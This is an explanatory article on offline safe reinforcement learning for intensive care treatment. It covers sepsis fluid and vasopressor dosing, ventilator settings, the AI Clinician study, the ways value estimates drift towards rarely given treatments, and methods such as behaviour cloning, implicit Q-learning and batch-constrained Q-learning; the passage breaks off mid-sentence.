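# Offline safe reinforcement learning for clinical treatment: policies learned from patient records under cost limits

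## Treating a patient as a sequence of decisions learned from records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. In medicine, it produces a treatment policy, a rule that gives a treatment, or probabilities over several treatments, for each state a patient may be in. Offline reinforcement learning derives the policy from a fixed set of records of past care, without treating any patients during training. Safe variants add restrictions intended to keep the policy from harming patients.

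Intensive care suits the method because staff monitor and chart each patient closely and change treatment many times a day. Much of the research concerns how to dose fluids and blood pressure drugs in sepsis and how to set a mechanical ventilator.

### Fluids and vasopressors

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction due to infection. Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) report about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the current international guideline. Clinicians measure the dysfunction with the SOFA score, which grades six organ systems (lungs, clotting, liver, circulation, nervous system, kidneys) and is higher for sicker patients. *Development Process of a Clinical Decision Support System for Empiric Antibiotic Therapies* defines sepsis as a rise of at least two points following an infection. In septic shock, the most severe form, blood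 pressure stays low despite adequate fluid, and up to 40% of patients die.

Antibiotics treat the infection, while clinicians keep blood flowing to the organs in two main ways. Intravenous fluid refills the circulation. A vasopressor, usually norepinephrine, raises blood pressure by narrowing the vessels that sepsis has widened. The guideline suggests starting with at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours and adding a vasopressor if the pressure remains low. Its panel rated the certainty of the evidence as low for the fluid volume and very low for the order of the two treatments.

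Too little fluid leaves the organs short of blood, while excess fluid accumulates in the tissues. Prescott and colleagues list longer ventilation, worsening kidney injury and higher mortality among the consequences of excess fluid. They cite an observational study of 612 American hospitals in which patients who received a moderate volume (a median of 4.0 litres) died less often than those who received 1.6 or 6.1 litres. This pattern is consistent with harm at both extremes, but doctors also give more fluid to sicker patients, so the comparison can't show whether the fluid volume caused the difference in deaths.

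Vasopressors also carry risks when the dose is too low or too high. Below a mean arterial pressure of roughly 60 mm Hg, blood flow to the organs falls along with the pressure, so too small a dose prolongs organ injury. Too much strains the heart. In a trial comparing targets of 65–70 and 80–85 mm Hg, the higher target led to more atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and no fewer deaths. The guideline recommends an initial target of 65 mm Hg for most adults.

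How much fluid to give after the first 30 mL/kg is an open question. Four randomised trials with 3,320 patients compared generous with sparing fluid at that stage and found no difference in mortality (risk ratio 1.00, 95% CI 0.91 to 1.10), and the panel accepts either approach. Some patients may still need more fluid and others less, which an average result would not show, so clinicians have to judge each case. Their judgments differ, which is why records of sepsis care contain so many different treatments for patients who look alike.

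### Three ventilator settings

A patient whose lungs fail needs a ventilator, and the clinician chooses its settings. Tidal volume is the size of each breath, in millilitres per kilogram of ideal body weight, which is based on height because lungs do not grow when a person gains weight. Positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP) is the pressure the ventilator keeps in the lungs at the end of each breath out. FiO2 is the fraction of oxygen in the gas the patient breathes in, from 21% in room air up to 100%.

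Large breaths overstretch the lung, while small ones can let carbon dioxide build up and parts of the lung collapse. With too little PEEP, the air sacs close and reopen at every breath, which injures them. Too much PEEP overinflates the lung and raises the pressure inside the chest, which hinders the return of blood to the heart and lowers blood pressure. Oxygen is toxic in high concentrations, but too little starves the organs. Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, name volume, pressure and low PEEP as the three triggers of ventilator-induced lung injury.

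The settings also depend on one another. Raising PEEP may open enough of the lung to allow a lower FiO2, but it may also lower blood pressure enough that the patient needs more vasopressor.

The evidence here is firmer than for fluids, at least for tidal volume. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), the Society of Critical Care Medicine's summary of the same guideline, strongly recommends 6 mL/kg over volumes above 10 mL/kg for patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe inflammatory failure of the lungs. It suggests 6–8 mL/kg over smaller volumes for sepsis patients whose lungs fail without that syndrome. It accepts either a higher or a lower oxygen target.

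### The Markov decision process

Clinicians decide on each of these treatments again every few hours, and each decision changes the patient's condition for the next one. The standard mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas give the following definitions in *ICU-Sepsis*, which presents a simulated sepsis environment for testing algorithms.

Time runs in steps $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ At step $t$ the patient is in a state $S_t$, a summary of vital signs, laboratory values and other features. The clinician takes an action $A_t$, which here means a dose or a setting. The transition function gives the probability that a patient in state $s$ who receives treatment $a$ will be in state $s'$ at the next step:

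$$p(s, a, s') = \Pr(S_{t+1} = s' \mid S_t = s, A_t = a)$$

Each step yields a reward $R_t$, a number that scores what happened. In ICU-Sepsis, the reward is 1 on the step when a patient reaches survival and 0 on every other step. The Markov assumption is that what happens next depends only on the present state and treatment, not on the patient's earlier history. For real patients, this holds only to the extent that the state includes everything that matters, and charts leave out a good deal.

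One patient's recorded sequence of states, treatments and outcomes is a trajectory. Its return is the sum of its rewards,

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R_t$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.99$, survival that arrives 18 steps from now is worth about 83% of survival now. With $\gamma = 1$ the delay costs nothing, and in ICU-Sepsis the expected return is then simply the probability that a patient survives.

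A policy $\pi(s, a)$ is the probability of giving treatment $a$ in state $s$. The behaviour policy, $\pi_b$, is the policy that produced the records. It reflects the combined treatment choices of many clinicians and was never written down, so researchers have to estimate it. The simplest method is counting. If the records contain 200 visits to a state and clinicians gave a certain dose at 30 of them, the estimate of $\pi_b$ for that dose in that state is 0.15.

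The Q-value $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return from giving treatment $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. It allows a comparison of treatments by their eventual result instead of their effect over the next few hours. Q-values at one step depend on those at the next, and the Bellman equation expresses that dependence:

$$Q^\pi(s, a) = \sum_{s'} p(s, a, s') \Big[ R(s, a, s') + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(s', a')\, Q^\pi(s', a') \Big]$$

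In words, the value of a treatment now is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the patient ends up, averaged over the places the patient might end up. The best possible policy takes the highest-valued treatment at every step, so its equation has a maximum where the average over $\pi$ stood:

$$Q^*(s, a) = \sum_{s'} p(s, a, s') \Big[ R(s, a, s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s', a') \Big]$$

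In an example with invented numbers and $\gamma = 1$, a patient's blood pressure is still low after the first fluids. With the best care from then on, the patient has a 0.9 chance of survival after stabilising and a 0.5 chance after deteriorating. More fluid stabilises the patient 60% of the time, so its Q-value is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. A vasopressor does so 70% of the time, which gives a Q-value of 0.78, so the optimal policy gives the vasopressor.

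That calculation needed the transition probabilities. Q-learning does without them and corrects its estimates from one observed transition at a time:

$$Q(s, a) \leftarrow Q(s, a) + \alpha \big[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a) \big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of each correction. If the next patient in the data received the vasopressor and deteriorated, then with $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate moves from 0.78 to 0.78 + 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.78) = 0.752. Over many patients, the increases and decreases average out. The update doesn't require the new policy to have chosen the treatment, so in principle it can run on records of treatments other people chose.

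### Why the policy has to come from records

In games and simulators, reinforcement learning programs usually generate their own data by trying actions, including bad ones, and learning from the results. In clinical treatment, bad actions would injure or kill patients, and an untrained program would need to try a great many of them to learn which to avoid.

Randomised trials experiment on patients, with consent procedures and safety monitoring, but they compare only a few treatment plans that doctors already consider defensible. The 65 trial, one of those behind the guideline's blood pressure targets, compared a single alternative with usual care, using data from 2,463 patients. A doctor who picks one of 25 dose combinations every four hours for three days has about $10^{25}$ possible sequences to choose from, too many for any series of trials to test.

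Hospitals' electronic records hold the results of an enormous number of treatment decisions. Choudhary and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning fits these records better than supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labeled with the right answer, because a chart shows the doses given and whether the patient lived but not which doses would have been right.

Most of the research draws on a few databases. MIMIC-III holds anonymised records of more than 60,000 intensive care admissions between 2001 and 2012 at one Boston teaching hospital, and MIMIC-IV is its successor. Researchers can use both after they take a course in data protection and sign an agreement. The eICU Collaborative Research Database covers many hospitals across the United States. Peine and colleagues count 200,859 stays in it, from 335 intensive care units in 2014 and 2015.

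### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), made sepsis a standard problem for reinforcement learning. Raghu and colleagues had already trained a neural network on MIMIC-III to choose among five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, according to the review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*. But the AI Clinician became the model that other researchers copied and criticized, and its design is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

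The team built the policy from 17,083 sepsis admissions in MIMIC-III. They tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 intensive care units in the eICU Research Institute database, which holds more than 3.3 million admissions and is larger than the public eICU release. They excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment. In such cases staff stop the vasopressor because they expect the patient to die, and an algorithm trained without that information could learn the wrong association from the sequence.

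For each MIMIC-III patient, they divided the record into four-hour steps, from up to 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it. Four hours is long for a patient in shock, and they later called the interval "quite coarse", a compromise with how often hospitals record data. Each step had 48 variables, including age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and the treatment so far. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar patients, which became the states. Two more states stood for death and discharge.

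The actions were combinations of fluid and vasopressor over the four hours. For each treatment, one level meant none, and the other four split the doses that clinicians had actually given into quarters:

| Level | Fluid (mL per 4 hours) | Highest vasopressor dose (µg/kg/min, as norepinephrine) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | up to 50 | up to 0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
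| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

Five levels of each make 25 actions. The reward was +100 at the end of the trajectory if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with a discount factor of 0.99. The team chose to reward survival, and not better blood pressure along the way, because treatments that improve a measurement in the short run have sometimes reduced survival.

They counted how often each treatment in each state led to each next state, and turned the counts into transition probabilities. They dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times. Then they solved for the best policy by policy iteration, which starts with an arbitrary policy, computes its values from the Bellman equation, switches every state to its highest-valued treatment and repeats until the policy stops changing. They did all this 500 times on different random selections of the data and kept the policy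 with the best lower confidence bound on its estimated value.

The evaluation on eICU patients had to use survival to hospital discharge instead of survival at 90 days. The clinicians' policy had an estimated value of 56.9 and the AI Clinician's 84.5, on a scale from −100 to +100. The learned policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. Patients had received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under the learned policy. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the policy's, and it rose as doses moved further above or below them. Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the AI Clinician's choices had a value "on average reliably higher" than those of human clinicians. The university's press release was titled *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

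None of those patients had received treatment from the AI Clinician. The team estimated both values from care that doctors had given on their own judgment, and critics soon disputed the estimation methods. In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) described the work as a proof of concept and the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. The 2018 paper is best read as the origin of a method and a set of design choices, with its survival claim treated as a hypothesis.

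### Staying close to clinicians, and limiting harm

The AI Clinician's only built-in safety measure was the cut-off that removed rarely seen transitions. Komorowski and colleagues defended it as a way to restrict the program to treatments that doctors choose fairly often. The restriction was loose by their own figures, since in 237 of the 750 states, nearly a third, the policy recommended a treatment that clinicians had chosen 5% of the time or less.

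Choudhary and colleagues tightened the cut-off when they rebuilt the model as ICU-Sepsis, and kept only treatments that occurred more than 20 times in a state. In their simulator, choosing at random among the remaining treatments gives 78% survival, the same as the clinicians' estimated policy, while the best policy reaches 88%. That is no argument for dosing at random. Trained physicians had made few poor decisions to begin with, and the filter had removed the unusual ones, so even a random choice was a reasonable treatment. (The paper warns against drawing any medical conclusions from the simulator.)

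Later work on safe offline reinforcement learning imposes two restrictions. One keeps the policy close to what clinicians did, because the value of treatments that hardly anyone received can't be established from the records. The other scores harm separately, as a cost at each step, and requires the expected total to stay under a set limit. These restrictions are distinct because what doctors usually do isn't necessarily safe.

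Common treatments can do harm. The ventilated MIMIC-III patients whom Peine and colleagues studied received an average tidal volume of 8.3 mL/kg, above the 6 mL/kg that they take as the well-supported limit. A policy that faithfully copied those records would also copy the high tidal volumes. The most widely used fluid, 0.9% saline, is another example. Prescott and colleagues link it to excess acid in the blood and to kidney injury, and they suggest balanced solutions, which contain less chloride, for most patients. In pooled studies, balanced solutions reduced the need for new dialysis or similar kidney support (odds ratio 0.86), with a smaller and uncertain effect on deaths. The AI Clinician's action grid recorded how much fluid a patient got but not which kind, so neither type of restriction on its policy could have steered it away from saline.

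Unusual treatments can be harmless. In the 65 trial, doctors let older patients in shock run at a lower blood pressure than was customary, averaging 67 mm Hg against 73 under usual care. These patients received less vasopressor, and 41.0% had died after 90 days, compared with 43.8% under usual care. A policy held tightly to the older records would have kept to the higher pressures. Whether a cost limit would have allowed the lower ones depends on what the designer counts as a cost. A limit on deaths or organ injury would have allowed them, but a limit on the hours spent below 65 mm Hg might well have ruled them out. It took a randomised trial to find out that the lower pressures were acceptable. An algorithm learning from records in which few patients had been treated that way would have had very little evidence for estimating either the benefit or the harm.

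## Why a policy learned from records drifts towards untried treatments

Ordinary Q-learning often gives its highest value estimates to treatments that very few patients received, even though the records hold little evidence about them. It therefore tends to recommend those treatments more often than doctors gave them.

The underlying problem is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training records and those a policy creates or meets in use. Some shift is unavoidable, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out, because a policy can do better than the doctors in the records only by doing something different. There are three kinds:

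- **Treatment shift:** the policy recommends a dose that clinicians rarely or never gave in that state.
- **State drift:** the policy's earlier choices bring patients into conditions that few recorded patients were in.
- **Patient shift:** the people treated differ from the people recorded, as when a policy moves to another hospital. This would trouble even a rule that copied the doctors exactly.

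State drift appears once the policy is treating patients, because training uses only recorded states. Treatment shift causes errors during training, because each Q-learning update includes the value of the next treatment with the highest estimated value, which may be one that nobody gave.

### A dose that two patients received

Suppose the records contain 1,000 patients in the same state. Doctors gave 900 of them a low dose of a drug, 98 a medium dose and 2 a high dose. The reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, and no further decisions follow.

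| Dose | Patients | Survivors | Estimated Q-value | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 720 | 0.80 | 0.77 to 0.83 |
| Medium | 98 | 76 | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| High | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.16 to 1.00 |

The interval for the high dose runs from 16% to 100% survival. Its lower end is the survival rate $p$ at which two out of two patients would survive only 2.5% of the time, so $p^2 = 0.025$ and $p = 0.16$. Even if the high dose killed half of patients, there would be a 25% chance that the first two both survived.

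Q-learning ignores the interval, so it compares 0.80, 0.78 and 1.00 and picks the high dose. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) proved a general version of this in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. When Q-learning runs on a fixed set of records, it converges to the best policy for an imaginary world in which every outcome occurs as often as it did in the records. In that world the high dose always works. If the records contain no example of a treatment, its value stays at the starting number the programmer chose.

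Requiring a minimum number of recorded uses, such as the AI Clinician's cut-off of five, would rule out the high dose here. The policy would still tend to favour less-tried treatments, because it picks the highest of several uncertain estimates.

### How the maximum selects errors

Write each estimate as the true value plus an error, $\hat{Q}(a) = Q(a) + \varepsilon_a$, and suppose that the errors average zero, so no single estimate is biased. The largest estimate is biased all the same:

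$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \hat{Q}(a)\big] \ge \max_a Q(a)$$

A treatment ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its estimate happens to be too high. If 25 treatments all had a true survival rate of 0.80, and their estimates had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest estimate would average about 0.90.

Choosing the treatment with the highest estimate favours rare treatments most, because small samples have the largest errors. Suppose the true survival rate on the high dose is 0.70, below the low dose's 0.80. This example leaves out the medium dose and treats the low-dose estimate as exact. Both high-dose patients survive 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), and the algorithm then chooses the high dose with an estimated value of 1.00. Otherwise one or both die, the estimate falls to 0.50 or 0, and the algorithm chooses the low dose at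 0.80. Over many such datasets, the estimated value of the chosen dose averages 0.90, while the patients' actual survival would average 0.75. Underestimates do no comparable harm here, because the algorithm then chooses a dose whose survival rate is well measured.

Fujimoto and colleagues use the term "extrapolation error" for the error in value estimates for unfamiliar pairs of state and treatment. They note that this error isn't necessarily positive, but that choosing the treatment with the highest estimated value turns it into a persistent overestimate.

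### How the error reaches earlier decisions

The Bellman update then carries the overestimate back to earlier decisions. Suppose that four hours earlier the doctors had a choice between more fluid and a vasopressor, with thousands of records for each. After more fluid, 60% of patients reach the state in the table and the other 40% reach a worse one, where survival is 0.5. If the low dose follows, the value of the fluid is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68. The vasopressor has a true value of 0.75, so it is the better choice.

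Q-learning instead uses its own estimate of 1.00 for the high dose and gets 0.6 × 1.00 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, so it now recommends the fluid. If the high dose really saves 70% of patients, 62% of those who follow this plan survive. The chance survival of two patients has changed the recommended treatment at a point where the records were plentiful.

The recorded deaths of patients who received fluid don't correct this. The update takes only the next state from the record and fills in everything after it from the algorithm's current estimates, a practice known as bootstrapping. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, trace how the errors build up. Let $\zeta_k(s,a)$ be the total error in a Q-value after $k$ rounds of updates, and $\delta_k(s,a)$ the new error made in round $k$, when the algorithm fits its estimates to their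 targets. Then

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} \zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\Big]$$

The total error is at most the new error, $\delta_k$, plus the discounted error inherited from the next state. Because this bound takes the maximum over next treatments, it depends on the one whose value is estimated worst. Kumar and colleagues expect $\delta_k$ to be large for out-of-distribution treatments, because training never compares those estimates with an outcome. If each round adds at most $\delta$, the total error over the AI Clinician's 18 four-hour steps can reach about 16.5 times $\delta$ with $\gamma = 0.99$.

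### Why trying the treatment would fix it

An online program that overestimated the high dose would give it to the next patients. If 14 of the next 20 survived, the estimate would drop to 16 out of 22, or 0.73, and the program would return to the low dose. Fujimoto and colleagues describe the overestimate as potentially useful in this setting, because it leads the program to gather data where its estimates are least certain. But six of the 20 patients would have died, compared with about four on the low dose.

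If a poor treatment appears in only two patient records and both patients survived, an offline program gets no new outcomes that could correct its estimate of the treatment. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes the result as a permanent overestimation of poor actions.

Robot simulations show how severe the effect can be, because researchers can run the finished policy and measure its reward. Fujimoto and colleagues trained two copies of a standard algorithm on identical data from a simulated hopping robot. One copy controlled the robot and generated the data, while the other, offline copy only learned from it and did much worse in every trial. In another test, an expert controller supplied a million steps of data. The offline copy soon chose movements the expert hadn't made, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

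Collecting more records may not help. Kumar and colleagues also trained a policy on expert data, for a simulated running robot. Its Q-values were large and positive while its actual returns were negative, and larger datasets didn't close the gap. More records would settle the question of the high dose, since 2 patients in 1,000 become 200 in 100,000, but a treatment that doctors never give won't appear in their records, however many are collected.

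These failures depend on how varied the data are. Levine and colleagues note that ordinary algorithms can do very well on data from a policy that chose actions at random, because no action is out of distribution. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested a less favourable case, Atari games recorded under a single policy, and found that the existing algorithms played worse than that policy.

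Clinical records are closer to the Atari case than to random play, because doctors share training and guidelines. In the sepsis data used by *A Conservative Q-Learning approach for handling distribution shift in sepsis treatment strategies* (2022), physicians rarely gave vasopressors unless the SOFA score was high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) reports that its learned policy looked weaker for patients with high SOFA scores, possibly because the records included too few of them. The paper advises that relying on the policy for those patients may be unwise.

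*Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation* (2020) used MIMIC-III and the same kind of 25-dose grid as the AI Clinician. Its Q-values had large standard errors in a rarely seen state, and departing from the physicians' choices sharply lowered the estimated value on held-out patients. These results agree with the robot experiments but are weaker evidence, because nobody could run the policies and the values were estimated from records.

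### Common doses that lead to unrecorded states

A policy can avoid every rare treatment and still choose a sequence of treatments that few or no patients in the records received. Suppose doctors give a litre of fluid at 30% of the four-hour steps at which a patient's blood pressure is low, which is common enough to pass any reasonable cut-off for rare treatments. A policy that always gives the litre will have given nine litres after 36 hours if the pressure stays low. If the doctors' choices at each step were independent, a run of nine would have a probability of $0.3^9$, or about 1 in 50,000, and the AI Clinician's 17,083 training admissions would probably not include one. In practice, doctors who have already given several litres usually become more reluctant to give another, which makes such runs even rarer.

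By then the patient may have fluid in the lungs and blood pressure that more fluid no longer raises, but the policy still has to recommend something. A neural network estimates each treatment's value by extrapolating from patients who were less overloaded with fluid. A clustering algorithm assigns the patient to the nearest group and recommends whatever suited that group. If the state omits the total fluid given so far, nothing in the input marks the patient as unusual.

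Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* that methods which only suppress rare treatments do not address unfamiliar states.

### Why long treatments are harder

Levine and colleagues use a deliberately easy problem to show how mistakes compound. The records give the correct treatment for every state they contain, and the policy only has to learn to copy it. In states like those in the records, it makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step. In the worst case, a single mistake puts the patient in an unfamiliar state, and the policy keeps making mistakes until the end. Over $H$ steps, the policy has $H$ chances to make that first mistake, and each can lead to mistakes on up to $H$ steps, so the expected number of mistakes can grow as $H^2\epsilon$. If the policy could train on the states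 that its own choices produce, with the correct treatments supplied there too, the worst-case expected number would grow only as $H\epsilon$.

With a 1% error rate and 18 decisions per patient, the worst case is about 1.6 mistakes, compared with 0.18 if mistakes don't compound. Doubling the number of decisions to 36 nearly quadruples the worst case to 5.9 mistakes, compared with 0.36 without compounding.

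Mistakes in real treatment do less damage than this, because a patient often recovers from one poor dose, and a doctor who overrides the policy may bring the patient back to a familiar state. But real records don't mark the correct treatments, and a policy that learns from rewards is also affected by the overestimated Q-values. The limit that Kumar and colleagues derive for this harder problem also grows with the square of the effective number of steps. It includes a factor for how far the policy's states can stray from the recorded ones, which can become infinite if the policy can reach states that aren't in the records.

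The number of decisions is partly the researcher's choice. A two-hour infusion can count as one decision or as twelve ten-minute decisions. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, observe that dividing the data more finely creates more opportunities for error. They suspect this is why policies trained on finely divided data did worse than expected in a diabetes simulator, even when the policies could adjust the insulin just as often in use.

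Long tasks cause problems even when no treatment is rare in the data. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) found that errors in the Q-values accumulated on long tasks even though the data covered all the actions evenly. Larger networks helped little or not at all.

Learning from shorter stretches of treatment, the obvious response, can make good and bad policies indistinguishable even with unlimited data, as *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves. This approach could miss the harm from fluid overload, for example. If the swelling and longer ventilation come days later, judging a policy on twelve-hour stretches would count the better blood pressure but not the later harm.

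### What a rare treatment may mean

An algorithm can estimate how far a treatment is from those in the records, but that distance doesn't explain why doctors rarely gave it. They may have done so because it does harm, because it was new, or because they kept it for the sickest patients, and each reason calls for a different policy.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) report a harmful example in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They applied a standard algorithm to the records of 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, and it tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Most such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the treatments doctors used had poor recorded results. The records included no comparable patients who went untreated, and the algorithm rated that untried option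 above the treatments with known deaths. Doctors treat patients in severe shock because they expect them to die otherwise, but the data don't include that expectation.

Good treatments can be rare in the records too. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) lists reasons why doctors may give the better option less often than the worse one, including patients' preferences, lack of time, limited experience and conflicting trials. A treatment introduced in the last months of a dataset would also be rare, however good it was.

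When doctors reserve a treatment for the sickest patients, its recorded results can look poor even if it works. Suppose these patients survive 45% of the time with a high dose and 30% without it, while everyone else gets a low dose and survives 80% of the time. If the state doesn't separate the two groups, the high dose has an estimated value of 0.45 and the low dose 0.80, even though the high dose improves survival among the patients who receive it. If the state records severity, the high dose is no longer rare, because it is the usual treatment for the sickest group. So whether a treatment counts as out of distribution depends partly on which measurements the researchers include in the state.

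A policy that penalises rarity handles all these cases the same way. It would rightly keep treating patients in severe shock, but it would also pass over the promising new option, and with a poorly chosen state it could withhold a drug from the patients who most need it. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) reviews the main families of offline methods, including cautious ones, and concludes that none removes the need to ask why doctors chose a treatment and which relevant variables are missing. The counts of doses and survivors fit all the explanations equally well, so explaining the results of the two patients on the high dose might require a doctor's notes, the pharmacology of the drug or a trial.

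## Keeping the policy close to what clinicians did

If a policy has to stay close to clinicians' practice, a lucky result in two patients has less influence on it. Offline methods use "close" in four senses:

- The policy copies clinicians and gives each treatment as often as they did.
- The policy may change those frequencies, but the total change must stay under a limit.
- The policy may choose freely only among treatments that clinicians gave often enough.
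- The policy may choose any treatment, but training lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar ones.

The 1,000-patient example from the previous section shows how they differ. Of the 900 patients on the low dose, 80% survived, as did 78% of the 98 on the medium dose and both patients on the high dose. Ordinary Q-learning picks the high dose.

### Copying

Behaviour cloning treats the records as worked examples and trains a program to predict the clinician's choice. Chun (2026), in *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU*, uses it as a baseline for vasopressor dosing. Training looks for the policy that makes the recorded choices most probable, by minimising

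$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[-\log \pi(s,a)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of records. For a single state, the minimum lies at the recorded shares. The cloned policy gives the low dose to 90% of patients, the medium dose to 9.8% and the high dose to 0.2%. If patients respond as before, 79.8% survive, the same as in the records.

Behavior cloning doesn't use rewards, so chance outcomes in two patients can't distort the policy. Without rewards, though, it also can't distinguish good decisions from bad ones. Chun notes that it may reproduce acceptable care but won't improve it.

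### Limiting the total change

A looser restriction lets the policy move away from the recorded shares by a limited amount. One common measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_b) = \sum_a \pi(s,a) \log \frac{\pi(s,a)}{\pi_b(s,a)}$$

This measure is zero when the policy chooses each treatment as often as clinicians did, and it grows as the policy shifts towards treatments they seldom chose. A policy that gives everyone the low dose scores 0.11, one that gives everyone the medium dose scores 2.3, and one that gives everyone the high dose scores 6.2.

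A divergence limit restricts how much a policy changes practice, whether or not the records support the change. With a limit of 0.3, the low dose is the only one that a policy can give to every patient. But a policy can also stay just under the limit by giving the high dose to 10% of patients and dividing the rest as clinicians did. The records contain only two uses of the high dose, and 10% is 50 times the clinicians' rate. Moving everyone to the medium dose would exceed the limit, although there is far more evidence for that dose.

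### Copying the better decisions more often

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) introduced, combines copying with values. Its training never uses the Q-value of a treatment that is missing from the records. It fits three quantities:

1. The value of a state, $V(s)$, fits the Q-values of the recorded treatments by minimising $|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2$, where $u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. The squared error has weight $\tau$ when the Q-value lies above $V(s)$ and $1-\tau$ when it lies below.
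2. The Q-value fits the target $r + \gamma V(s')$ by ordinary squared error. This replaces the maximum over next treatments that caused the trouble in Q-learning.
3. The policy clones the records, but each recorded decision has weight $\exp\big(\eta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))\big)$, so better decisions count for more.

The expectile $\tau$ determines how close $V(s)$ is to the value of the best recorded treatment. As *HOFLON* (2025) explains, $V(s)$ is the ordinary average when $\tau$ is 0.5 and approaches the highest value among the recorded treatments as $\tau$ approaches 1.

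In the example, $V(s)$ is 0.798 at $\tau = 0.5$, 0.801 at 0.9, 0.831 at 0.99 and 0.933 at 0.999. The high dose has almost no influence at moderate settings because it appears in only two records, but at 0.999 it raises $V(s)$ enough to cause an error in the previous section's choice, made four hours earlier, between more fluid and a vasopressor worth 0.75. The value of more fluid depends on $V(s)$, and with $V(s) = 0.933$ it is 0.6 × 0.933 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.76, so fluid is again wrongly ranked above the vasopressor.

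Increasing the other setting, $\eta$, moves the policy from copying clinicians toward choosing the highest-valued treatment (*Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience*, 2025). At $\eta = 0$ the policy is behaviour cloning. It gives the high dose 0.4% of the time at $\eta = 3$ and 98% of the time at $\eta = 50$.

Robot benchmarks show a similar sensitivity. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) changed IQL's settings one at a time, and a high expectile lowered its total return by 16.2%.

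### Allowing only treatments seen often enough

Fujimoto and colleagues also introduced batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). In its simplest form it is ordinary Q-learning with a shorter list of next treatments:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a':\,(s',a') \in \mathcal{D}} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

The maximum covers only treatments that someone received in state $s'$. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that in a deterministic world, starting from any recorded state, the resulting policy does at least as well as the one that produced the records. In such a world, the same treatment in the same state always has the same result, so one record is enough to learn that result. Patients' responses aren't deterministic, and this version of BCQ still picks the high dose because two patients received it.

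The neural network version instead uses the likelihood of a treatment in a given state. A generative model learns to produce treatments like those in the records for that state. At each decision, the algorithm draws $n$ candidates from this model, and a second network adjusts each by at most $\Phi$. The policy chooses the adjusted candidate with the highest Q-value. Two networks estimate each Q-value, and training gives more weight to the lower estimate, which penalises uncertain estimates.

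With one candidate ($n = 1$) and no adjustment ($\Phi = 0$), the method is close to behaviour cloning, and with unlimited candidates and adjustments it becomes ordinary Q-learning. If the generative model reproduced the recorded shares exactly, the high dose would appear among 10 candidates 2% of the time and among 1,000 candidates 86% of the time.

*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* introduced a version for discrete choices, which beat the earlier algorithms in its Atari tests. It suits a grid of doses. Chun gives the rule as a threshold $\kappa$ on the estimated behaviour policy:

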